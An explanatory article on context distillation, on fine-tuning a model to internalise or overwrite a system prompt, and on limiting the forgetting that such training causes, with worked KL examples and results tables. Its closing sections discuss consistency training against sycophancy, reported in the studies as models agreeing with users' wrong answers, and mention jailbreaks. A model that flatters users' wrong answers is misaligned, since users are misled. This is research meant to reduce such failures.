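# Fine-tuning for or against a system prompt's effects without losing general ability

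## What a system prompt changes, and what fine-tuning changes

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer or operator places before a conversation with a language model. It can be a single line, such as "Reply in French", or a ten-page description of how a bank's support assistant should treat customers. The instructions affect the model only while they are in the prompt. Fine-tuning is the other common way to change what a model does. A developer trains the model further on chosen examples, and the change stays in the model.

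Developers sometimes use fine-tuning to internalise or overwrite a system prompt's effects. Internalising a prompt, also known as context distillation, means training a model to behave without the prompt as it did with it. One reason to do this is to save compute, since instructions can be more than ten times as long as the task they describe. Overwriting a prompt means training a model with the prompt present on responses that do not follow it. A developer might want this when a prompt asks for something the model should never do. Both kinds of training can damage abilities unrelated to the prompt.

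### One token at a time

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, put a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, and some are now larger. Given a stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. In the notation of Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Starts, Better Ends*, the probability of a whole response $y = (y_1, \ldots, y_T)$ to an input $x$ is

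$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})$$

Each token has one factor. The factor for token $t$ depends on $y_{<t}$, the part of the response already written. Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, usually billions of numbers set by earlier training.

A system prompt $c$ goes in front of the input, so each factor becomes $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t})$, but the weights $\theta$ don't change. Suppose a user asks why ice floats, and the model has so far written "Ice is less dense than liquid water". With no system prompt, it might give a 50% probability to ending there and 50% to continuing with "because". With the system prompt "Answer in one short sentence", the probability of ending might rise to 90% (these numbers are invented). If the prompt is removed, the probability returns to 50%.

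A system prompt can greatly improve a model's accuracy without any training, but only while the prompt is present. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, a system prompt written for safety classification, and its accuracy rose from 30.7% to 69.5%.

### What training does to the weights

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given responses to given inputs. For each pair, the training program computes a loss,

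$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which is small when the model already finds the response likely. The program then works out, for every weight, which way to nudge it so that the loss falls, and nudges it. The learning rate sets the size of the nudge.

The loss contains no term for any other input, but the model uses the changed weights to compute every response. Training on the question about ice can therefore change what the model writes about steam, or about tax law. Developers want some of this spillover because nobody can write a training example for every question. A developer who wants brief answers, for example, wants them on questions outside the training set too. Unwanted changes spread through the same shared weights, and it takes experiments to find out how far, because the formula doesn't determine it.

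Many of those experiments use LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small added set. LoRA changes a weight matrix $W$ to $W + BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the inner dimension (the "rank") of $BA$ is 16, $B$ and $A$ together hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in $W$.

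A model can forget under LoRA even though its original weights never change, because the sum $W + BA$ acts on every input, just as a changed $W$ would. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on mathematical text. LoRA learned less of the new material than ordinary fine-tuning did and forgot more of the old.

### Two prompts, two training examples

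A developer might want a model to internalise the system prompt "Answer in one short sentence", so that it answers briefly without being given the prompt. The developer puts the prompt in front of the question "Why does ice float?" and the model replies, "Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water." The training example pairs that reply with the question, without the system prompt.

The developer wants the model to resist the other prompt, "Agree with whatever answer the user proposes". Here the prompt stays in the training input. The user's message is "What is 7 × 8? I think it's 54", and the model is trained to respond "It's 56, not 54." The developer can get that response by asking the same model the same question without the system prompt.

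Both of these are target examples, which are training examples that teach the intended change in behaviour. Positive examples are training examples of behaviour the model should keep. They come from, or closely resemble, the original model's training data or text it would write itself, where the original model is the model before this round of fine-tuning. For the brevity prompt, a positive example could be a full worked solution to a hard mathematics problem. For the agreement prompt, it could be a French reply under the system prompt "Reply in French", since a model that learns to disregard one system prompt might learn to disregard them all.

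Which model wrote the responses also matters. Data is on-model if the model being trained wrote the responses, under any prompt, and off-model if a different model did. On-policy data is on-model data that the current model writes during training, under the same prompt it is being trained on, so the data changes as the model does. The sentence about ice is on-model but not on-policy, because the model wrote it under a prompt that the training input doesn't include.

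Much of the literature would call that sentence "off-policy", along with anything a different model wrote. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, avoid the term because it groups together data that can do very different amounts of harm. They had a model rewrite another model's responses in its own words, then trained it on the rewrites. Those rewrites are off-policy in the usual sense, but training on them did far less harm than training on rewrites by GPT-4.1.

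*Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, a LessWrong post, describes an experiment even closer to the ice example. Models wrote replies under a system prompt telling them to talk like a pirate, and were then trained on those replies under a normal system prompt. They lost little or nothing on most tests. This is mildly reassuring about internalising a system prompt's effects in general, but less so about internalising brevity, because a model can talk like a pirate and still show every step of a calculation, while a model trained to be brief may leave steps out.

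### Measuring the distance between two models

To say how far a prompt or a round of training has moved a model, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same vocabulary $V$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v \in V} P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Go back to the half-written reply about ice, and pretend that the vocabulary has just two entries, "end" and "because". Let $P$ be the model with the brevity prompt (0.9 and 0.1) and $Q$ the same model without it (0.5 and 0.5). With natural logarithms,

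$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = 0.9 \log\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \log\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$$

Swapping the two gives a different answer:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = 0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511$$

The order of the two distributions matters because the average is weighted by the first one's probabilities. Ye et al. and Dong et al. both put the model being trained first, which gives the "reverse" KL divergence. The "forward" divergence puts the prompted model first. In either order, the divergence is zero once the model gives 0.9 and 0.1 without the prompt, which means training has fully internalised the prompt at this point in the text.

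The same divergence can also measure the damage fine-tuning does. Marek and colleagues define forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data, and they compute the divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on text where the outputs should not have changed. The exact calculation sums over tens of thousands of tokens at every position, so researchers approximate it. Snell and colleagues estimated the prompted model's distribution from 100 sampled tokens, and Ye's group summed over only the tokens to which the model in training assigned the highest probability.

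### Catastrophic forgetting

Researchers worried about this kind of damage long before language models existed. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network the 17 single-digit sums that include a one, then trained it on the 17 that include a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts that the network's score on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of training on the twos, to 1% after ten, and to zero by round 15. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one also forget the first, but gradually. Researchers came to call the abrupt kind catastrophic forgetting, and they traced it to the network storing all its knowledge in a single shared set of weights, which also lets it generalise.

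An early remedy for forgetting was rehearsal, now usually called replay, which mixes some of the old training material in with the new. Researchers tried various ways of choosing the old items, and all of them reduced forgetting. Anthony Robins showed in 1995 that rehearsal could work without the original items. He fed random inputs to the trained network, recorded its outputs, and rehearsed those pairs, which worked, though less well than using the original items. Others measured how long a network took to relearn what it had lost. Often it relearned very quickly, so some of the knowledge must have survived in the weights, but later work found more severe losses. Similarly, when a language model fails a test, it may have lost the ability or only stopped using it.

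### Why training for brevity is risky

Four tests come up again and again in this work:

- IFEval measures whether a response obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.
- MMLU measures knowledge across dozens of academic and professional subjects, with multiple-choice questions.
- MATH-500 measures mathematical problem-solving on 500 competition problems.
- GPQA Diamond measures scientific knowledge and reasoning, with hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

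An MMLU answer can be a single token, while a MATH-500 problem generally takes a long chain of steps. Each new token a language model produces depends on the text so far, so writing down an intermediate result makes it available for the next step. A model that has learned to answer in one short sentence has no written intermediate results to use, so it could keep its MMLU score and still fail at mathematics.

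Several experiments bear on how real the danger is. In *Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models* (2026), accuracy on problems from a mathematics competition fell from 69% to 42% as the average response shrank from 220 words to 31. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) reported the largest losses in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 800 of its own correct solutions. Training on solutions of about 12,000 tokens did little harm, but training on solutions of about 2,000 tokens lowered its MATH-500 score from 92% to 66% and its score on the 2024 AIME, a harder American contest, from 55% to 20%.

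That result probably overstates the harm from brevity, because the model had access to a correct solution when it wrote the short ones. It was learning to write as if it already had the answer, which a brevity prompt doesn't provide.

CRISP, which trains the instruction "Solve concisely and correctly" into a model's weights, is a closer match. According to Hugging Face's *CRISP* model card, Qwen3-8B (an open model from Alibaba) kept its MATH-500 score of 95.7% while writing 57% fewer tokens. Its score on the 2025 AIME fell from 70.4% to 58.8%, and it lost three points on GPQA Diamond and one on MMLU. The AIME result is imprecise because the test has only 30 problems. The untrained model scored 62.1% on that AIME with the same instruction in its prompt, which suggests that most of the loss came from the brevity itself. If so, fine-tuning that perfectly reproduces a brevity prompt's effects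 will also reproduce the drop in accuracy.

Dong and colleagues found evidence on the other side when they also trained Qwen3-8B to be concise. Its MATH-500 score rose from 86.2% to 92.0% as its average response shrank from 3,099 tokens to 1,115. But they cut every response off at 8,192 tokens, so any response that hit the limit before reaching an answer scored zero. Under that limit the untrained model scored only 26% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 70% on the CRISP card, where the limit was 30,000 tokens. Much of the improvement may therefore come from finishing within the limit.

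The cap can't explain everything, though. In the CRISP tests, with the longer limit, a different 8-billion-parameter model got better at mathematics after training to be concise. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that, on problems where large models do worse than small ones, asking for brevity raised the large models' accuracy by 26 points. Asking for only the answer lowered accuracy for both large and small models.

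So trimming a rambling solution can be harmless or even helpful, but losses occur when it removes steps the model needed. In the CRISP experiments, Qwen3-8B scored 65.8% on the 2025 AIME instead of 58.8% when it was instructed not to over-compress hard problems. "Answer in one short sentence" has no such exception and is far stricter than an instruction to be concise.

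## Training a prompted behaviour into the weights

The basic recipe for internalising a system prompt has four steps:

1. Collect inputs, such as questions that users might ask.
2. Put the system prompt in front of each input and sample a response from the model.
3. Delete the system prompt, keeping the input and the response.
4. Fine-tune the same model on the resulting pairs.

Nobody has to write or grade responses. Researchers call the prompted model the teacher and the model being trained the student. The two usually start with the same weights, so at first the prompt is the only difference between them.

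If $\pi_0$ is the original model, $c$ the system prompt and $\mathcal{D}$ the collection of inputs, the training program minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid c, x)} \big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

This is the ordinary SFT loss, averaged over inputs $x$ and sampled responses $y$. The prompt $c$ affects the responses but is not included in the student's input.

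Training on sampled responses throws away information. At each position the teacher computes a probability for every token, but the sample records only the token that was drawn. If the teacher gives 90% to ending the sentence about ice and 10% to "because", the student needs many samples to learn that ratio. A common alternative is to train on the probabilities, by minimising the KL divergence between teacher and student at each position. Snell and colleagues did this because single samples gave a noisy training signal.

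### Early versions

The name "context distillation" comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, by Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021). Their prompt contained 14 example conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. Its roughly 4,600 words took up most of the model's context window (the amount of text it can read at once) and used computing time on every request.

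Fine-tuning directly on the 14 conversations makes a model more likely to produce similar text, whereas putting them in the prompt gives it something to continue from. Askell and colleagues illustrated this difference with the sequence 1, 2, 3, …, 63. A model with that sequence in its prompt expects 64 next, while one fine-tuned on it learns that text tends to look like counting but doesn't expect a new text to begin with 64.

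Their procedure also differed from the four steps above because the teacher didn't write any responses. They took existing text, half of it generic pretraining data and half from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Before each piece of text, they put the 14 conversations and a marker for the start of a new conversation. They ran the teacher, a 52-billion-parameter model, on the combined text and stored its 50 most likely next tokens at each position, with their probabilities. They then trained models of several sizes to reproduce those probabilities without the conversations.

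So half of the training text resembled what the models had originally learned from, which probably helped preserve their abilities. A few polite conversations in the prompt shouldn't much change how a model continues an ordinary web page, so training on that half would mostly have taught it to stay as it was. Anthropic used the same mixture again in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), with a learning rate one-twentieth of the pretraining rate.

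Distillation did little harm to performance. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the distilled models scored slightly worse than the originals. Models with the conversations in their prompt also scored slightly worse, and changing the test's format affected scores much more. Contractors who chatted with both the prompted and distilled models preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time.

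Snell and colleagues came closer to internalising an instruction. They used an 11-billion-parameter model and ten language tasks, each with a description and a few worked examples in the prompt. Without the prompt, the model received only the raw input, with no indication of the task, and scored 9.0 on a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. Distillation raised the score to 34.7, compared with 43.4 for the prompted teacher, and the student needed one-eleventh as many tokens. The same model also generated the practice inputs from a few examples, so the first step of the recipe didn't need a human-written dataset.

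Another of their experiments shows why the choice of training inputs matters. They trained a model to associate four tasks with index numbers, so that "[0]" might mean one kind of classification and "[1]" another, then shuffled the numbers and trained it again. When each task's training examples used only that task's usual inputs, the model made little use of the index and mostly inferred the task from the input. It performed the input's usual task with 61% accuracy even when the index called for a different one. When every index appeared with every kind of input, that figure fell to 16%, while accuracy with the right index barely changed, from 68% to 70%. By the same logic, a developer who trains a model to be brief using only science questions may get a model that is brief only on science questions.

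To prevent forgetting, Snell's group mixed 10,000 distillation examples with 65,536 examples of other tasks when they distilled step-by-step addition into the 11-billion-parameter model. The model's accuracy at adding eight-digit numbers without written steps rose from 1% to 17%, and its score on the other tasks stayed about the same (57 before, 58 after).

### Where Llama 2 applied its safety prompt

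A prompt can improve some responses and spoil others, as Meta found when it trained its Llama 2-Chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how the model wrote replies with a safety prompt present, such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", and Meta then trained it on those replies with the prompt removed. Meta generated the safety prompts from a template with different adjectives. This training quickly improved how the model handled difficult requests, before a later stage of reinforcement learning.

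Meta did this only for adversarial requests, which people had written to provoke unsafe replies. On ordinary requests, the distillation made replies worse and made the model refuse more harmless questions. Even on adversarial requests, adding the safety prompt could make an already good reply vaguer, with generic warnings in place of an answer.

Meta therefore filtered the replies with a reward model it had already trained on human ratings to score safety. For each adversarial request, the reward model scored the reply with the safety prompt and the reply without it, and Meta kept the prompted reply only if it scored higher. Safety prompts tailored to the type of risk, with a template for the answer, produced higher-scoring replies than generic ones.

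Distillation didn't fully replace Llama 2-Chat's safety prompt. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) points out that Meta still ran all the evaluations in its report with a safety prompt, to improve the results further. But the distillation covered only some adversarial requests, so this is weak evidence about how completely the method can train a prompt into the weights.

Both of Meta's choices would make sense for training a model to give short answers. A developer could leave out hard mathematics problems and keep a short answer only if it is as correct as the long one. That keeps bad examples out of the training data, but the trained model might still stop writing out its steps on the problems the developer left out.

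### On-policy context distillation

In the basic recipe, the student learns to predict each token from text the teacher wrote, but in use it continues text it wrote itself. If it departs from what the teacher would have written, it has to continue from text unlike its training data, a problem known as exposure bias. For example, the student might still sometimes write "because" after "Ice is less dense than liquid water". The prompted teacher rarely did, so few training examples show how to end such a sentence quickly.

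On-Policy Context Distillation, the method that Ye and colleagues proposed, trains on the student's own text instead. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The student reads an input without the system prompt and writes a complete response.
2. The teacher reads the system prompt, the input and the student's response. It writes nothing, but computes a probability for each possible next token at every position in the response.
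3. The training program measures the reverse KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's probabilities at each position, and averages over the response.
4. The program changes the student's weights to reduce that average. The updated student writes the next batch of responses.

In symbols, let $s_t = \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$ be the student's probabilities at position $t$, and let $q_t$ be the teacher's, which also depend on the prompt $c$. For responses of $T$ tokens, the loss is

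$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\left[\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(s_1 \,\|\, q_1) + \cdots + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(s_T \,\|\, q_T)}{T}\right]$$

The important difference from the earlier loss is that $y$ now comes from $\pi_\theta$, the student, without the prompt.

If the student writes "because", the teacher computes probabilities for what comes next, given the instruction to answer in one short sentence. It might assign a high probability to a few words that finish the thought and a low one to the start of a long explanation of hydrogen bonds. This corrects the student at the point where it went wrong.

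Ye's group ran this for 50 rounds on each system prompt, with 128 responses per round and at most 512 tokens per response. The student must generate new responses throughout training, whereas the basic recipe can generate all its data before training starts.

### Forward and reverse KL

The direction of the divergence matters when the student can't match the teacher exactly and has to be wrong in one way or another.

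Suppose the prompted teacher starts its answer with "Ice" 49% of the time, with "Because" 49% of the time, and with "Great", as in "Great question!", 2% of the time. Suppose also that training can reach only two students. The broad student uses both good openings but says "Great" far too often. The narrow student almost always says "Ice". (All these numbers are invented.)

| | "Ice" | "Because" | "Great" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
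|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | | |
| Broad student | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Narrow student | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.40 |

Forward KL is lower for the broad student and reverse KL is lower for the narrow one. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability. The teacher hardly ever says "Great", so the broad student's main fault has little weight, while the narrow student pays heavily for neglecting "Because":

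$$0.49 \log\frac{0.49}{0.90} + 0.49 \log\frac{0.49}{0.08} + 0.02 \log\frac{0.02}{0.02} \approx -0.30 + 0.89 + 0 = 0.59$$

Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability. The broad student assigns "Great" a probability of 0.30, compared with the teacher's 0.02, so that token adds $0.30 \log(0.30/0.02) \approx 0.81$ to the student's total.

Reverse KL penalizes a student model for writing things the teacher wouldn't, while forward KL penalizes it for missing things the teacher would write. When the goal is to train in a system prompt's effects, writing things the teacher wouldn't is usually the worse error. For example, a developer who wants short answers would rather lose some variety in how they begin than have 30% of them begin with "Great question!"

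### How well it worked

Ye and colleagues tested two system prompts, one for multiple-choice medical questions and one for deciding whether text was hateful or offensive. The teacher and student were the same size, and the teacher's weights stayed fixed. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Ordinary distillation" means training on the teacher's text with forward KL.

| Prompt | Model | No prompt | With prompt | Ordinary distillation | On-policy distillation |
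|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical | Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical | Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety | Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety | Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

On-policy distillation came first in five of the six cases. In the sixth, Llama-3.2-3B with the safety prompt, the two methods were practically tied. Some of the other gaps are small too. Each test had about 500 questions, so the 1.5-point lead for Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions amounts to seven or eight answers.

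Both kinds of distillation beat the prompted model in every row, which is odd because the students were supposed to copy it. Part of the reason may be that the researchers saved the student every two rounds and reported the average of its three best test scores, which favours the trained models. Practice on the task probably helped too. Llama-3.2-3B started at 30.7% on a yes-or-no task, which is worse than guessing, so many of its early failures were probably replies without a usable answer. Practice in answering in the right form would fix those even if the model learned nothing else from the prompt.

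The table also can't show how much of the improvement comes from the choice of text and how much from the direction of the KL, because both change at once. On-policy distillation uses the student's text and reverse KL, while ordinary distillation uses the teacher's text and forward KL.

To check for forgetting, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the safety prompt and tested it on medical questions. On-policy distillation kept accuracy at about the original level, while ordinary distillation left it about 4 points lower. But the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model, so ordinary distillation trained the student on another model's text. The gap may reflect harm from that text as much as any advantage of on-policy training.

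Other experiments in the same paper avoid that problem because they used the same model as teacher and student. The prompt contained lessons that a model had drawn from earlier mathematics problems or simple games. Ordinary distillation lowered IFEval scores by about 2 points at most, and on-policy distillation lowered them by less than 1. Both methods therefore caused little forgetting, though on-policy distillation caused less because its data pulls the model less far from its starting point.

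The teacher's weights need to stay fixed, or at least change slowly. Ye's group also tried using the current student, with the prompt added, as its own teacher. On Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, accuracy was 18.8% with this changing teacher and 53.9% with a fixed one. On medical questions with a small Qwen model, the figures were 50.0% and 56.8%. Some runs with a changing teacher got worse as training went on. Every update to the student also changes the target it is trained to match, so errors can build up. Using a running average of the student's past weights as the teacher reduces the problem.

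The loss also doesn't constrain what the student does when the prompt is present. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Returns* that putting the prompt back after this kind of training lowered accuracy in 8 of 14 setups.

### Can a model's own prompted responses do harm?

The pirate experiment directly tested the basic recipe by training models on their own pirate-style replies to ordinary chat requests, with the pirate prompt removed. For comparison, the researchers also trained each model on its own ordinary answers. Scores generally fell only slightly, except on IFEval, where they fell further.

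A pirate voice breaks some of the instructions that IFEval checks, so that loss seems to come from the behaviour itself, and a model given the pirate prompt would probably lose points too. Anyone internalising a prompt can check for this by comparing the trained model with the original model, run both with and without the prompt. If the prompted original shows the same loss, the prompt causes it and better training data won't help. Training caused any loss that appears only in the trained model.

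The result also suggests that training on responses the model wouldn't have written unprompted isn't harmful in itself, though this doesn't hold in every case. *MixSD* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model learned facts about invented people and places. In one condition, the researchers put the correct answer in the model's prompt, let the model state it in its own words, and trained it on that response without the prompt. This is the basic recipe, with a fact in place of an instruction.

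The next table shows the average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The figures in brackets are the share of the invented facts that the model learned. The last column shows the results for the researchers' own method, explained below.

| Model | Original | SFT on given answers | Model's own prompted answers | MixSD, half mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56.5 | 14.3 (99%) | 8.6 (96%) | 40.3 (97%) |
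| Qwen3-4B | 82.6 | 43.2 (100%) | 76.4 (99%) | 77.5 (89%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.2 | 46.1 (100%) | 66.7 (100%) | 72.4 (97%) |

For the two larger models, the basic recipe prevented most of the damage that SFT on the given answers caused. But with the same recipe, the smallest model's MATH-500 score fell from 72.4% to 5.4%, which was lower than after ordinary SFT.

The training data may explain the contrast with the pirates. The pirate replies covered a wide range of requests, and the models only had to change their manner of speaking. The small Qwen model had to memorise a narrow set of implausible facts. A system prompt is usually more like the pirate case, but on-model data may not be safe for a developer with a small model and a narrow set of inputs.

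On-policy training didn't prevent the small model's loss of general ability either. *MixSD* includes a version in which the student wrote the answers and a teacher that could see the fact scored them. When the model was learning invented facts, this version preserved less general ability than the basic recipe at all three model sizes. When it was learning new arithmetic operations, this version preserved slightly more at all three. The advantage that Ye and colleagues found may therefore depend on what the model is learning.

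### Keeping target examples close to the model's own distribution

The mixing method in the last column of the table builds each target example one token at a time, using two copies of the original model, one with the fact in its prompt and one without. At each position, the next token comes from the copy without the fact with probability $\lambda$, and from the copy with the fact otherwise. Both copies then continue from the same text. The student trains on the finished text with the ordinary SFT loss.

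Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the basic recipe. A larger $\lambda$ gives text closer to what the model would have written anyway, but the model learns somewhat less. For Qwen3-8B, $\lambda = 0.5$ kept the general average at its original level, and the model still learned 97% of the facts. At $\lambda = 0.7$ it learned only 73%.

The researchers also counted the training tokens to which the original model gave a probability below about 1 in 3,000. These made up 27–42% of the given answers in the fact datasets, but only 4–8% of the text mixed at $\lambda = 0.3$. The mixed text still included most of the distinct unlikely tokens, which carry the new information.

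Some benchmarks had losses that don't show in the averages, though. Qwen3-4B with $\lambda = 0.5$ roughly kept its MATH-500 and coding scores, but it fell from 62.9% to 55.0% on the 2024 AIME and from 77.6% to 59.9% on MMLU.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) describes DiSC, a method that trains on existing documents without generating any text. It splits each document at several points. At each split, the teacher receives all the text before the split and the next sentence, while the student receives only the next sentence. Training minimises the forward KL divergence between their predictions for that sentence. The student can match the teacher's predictions only if its weights store what the earlier part of the document said.

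DiSC resembles Askell and colleagues' method, but uses the opening of the document in place of the 14 conversations. It trains the student only to match the probabilities that the same model would give with the earlier text in its context, whereas ordinary fine-tuning pushes the student towards a probability of 1 for every word in the document, however surprising.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 synthetic news stories that contradicted what the model knew. They then asked it questions about the stories, and tested it on IFEval, on a hard set of mathematics problems and on HumanEval, a coding test:

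| | News questions | IFEval | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 |
| Fine-tuning, tuned for learning | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
| Fine-tuning, tuned for retention | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 81.7 |
| DiSC, tuned for retention | 44.2 | 77.7 | 44.3 | 76.2 |

The third row is a fairer comparison for DiSC than the second, which makes DiSC look like a cure for forgetting. For the last two rows, the researchers tried ten learning rates and picked the one at which the model learned the most without losing more than about 5 points on any of the three general tests. With the learning rate chosen this way, ordinary fine-tuning preserved about as much general ability as DiSC did, but the model learned more with DiSC for the same amount of forgetting.

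Padmanabhan and colleagues also tested a simpler method: having the model rewrite each document in its own words, then fine-tuning it on the rewrites. This didn't reliably reduce forgetting. Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.9% on IFEval after training on the rewrites and 65.8% after training on the originals. Qwen3-8B did much worse with the rewrites, scoring 49.9% compared with 75.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy got a more favourable result for a model's own rewrites, but they compared them with rewrites by GPT-4.1 rather than with the original text, so the two findings are compatible. It may also matter that a false news story still surprises the model after it has rephrased the story.

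DiSC and MixSD both teach knowledge from text, and neither was tested on internalising an instruction. DiSC would be fairly easy to adapt, since a system prompt can replace the document's opening. MixSD's token mixing looks riskier. A fact may depend on a few unlikely words, which the copy of the model with the fact in its prompt can supply, but an instruction such as "Answer in one short sentence" depends on the model stopping at the right moment. In the ice example, the prompted model ends the sentence after "water" 90% of the time and the unprompted model 50% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the target examples would end there $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 78\%$ of the time, so the student would learn a weaker version of the instruction.

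## Training a model not to follow a prompt, while it still follows others

Overwriting a system prompt reverses the basic recipe for internalising one: the developer samples responses without the prompt and trains the model with it. In the earlier notation, the loss becomes

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)} \big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid c, x)\big]$$

The system prompt $c$ has moved from the teacher's input to the student's.

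The main difficulty is controlling how broadly the model generalizes. The loss is equally low whether the model learns to ignore only this prompt, all prompts about agreeing, or all system prompts. The training data must therefore include other examples that raise the loss if the model ignores other prompts.

### Four ways to pair a prompt with a response

| Pairing | System prompt | User's message | Response | What it teaches |
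|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | "Agree with whatever answer the user proposes" | "What is 7 × 8? I think it's 54" | "It's 56, not 54" | Don't follow this prompt |
| Inoculation prompting | "Agree with whatever answer the user proposes" | "What is 7 × 8? I think it's 54" | "You're right, it's 54" | Agree with wrong answers when a prompt asks for it |
| Positive example with a prompt | "Reply in French" | "Why does ice float?" | An explanation in French | Keep following legitimate prompts |
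| Positive example without a prompt | None | "Why does ice float?" | An ordinary explanation | Keep behaving as before |

Inoculation prompting serves a different purpose from overwriting. A developer uses it when the training data already contains an unwanted behaviour and removing the bad examples would take too much work. It looks self-defeating in the table because it trains the model to do what the developer doesn't want. But the added prompt gives the model a reason for the behaviour, so the model learns less of it as a general habit.

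### Consistency training

The best-tested form of overwriting is consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not its input contains misleading text. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, describe a procedure with four steps:

1. Take a clean prompt, such as "What is 7 × 8?"
2. Sample a response from the model before training starts.
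3. Add misleading text to the prompt, such as "I think it's 54, but what do you think?"
4. Fine-tune the model to give the original response to the altered prompt.

The method doesn't require anyone to supply correct answers, but it can only spread good behaviour that the model already has. If the model answers 54 when asked for 7 × 8, this training will make it give that wrong answer more consistently.

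Chua, Rees and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, applying it to GPT-3.5-Turbo. They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when something in the prompt pointed to it. Training on prompts in which the user suggested an answer cut that effect by 86% on new tasks. It also cut the effect of eight other kinds of misleading cue by 37% on average, compared with 12% for a control model trained on its own answers to prompts without such cues. When the training prompts used one phrasing of the suggestion instead of dozens, the reduction for the other cues was only 20%.

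Irpan and colleagues tested the method on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth. They trained five Google models on multiple-choice questions in which the user favoured a wrong answer. They then inserted wrong suggestions into MMLU questions and measured how often each model avoided them, along with its accuracy on the unaltered questions. For comparison, they trained each model on responses GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote for the earlier study. All figures are percentages.

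| Model | Avoids suggestion: original | Own responses | GPT-3.5 responses | MMLU: original | Own responses | GPT-3.5 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 61.8 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 52.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 70.3 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 73.0 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 81.4 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 66.4 |

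Training each model on its own responses made it less sycophantic and barely changed its MMLU score. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on GPT-3.5's responses lowered its MMLU score by 24 points and made it more sycophantic.

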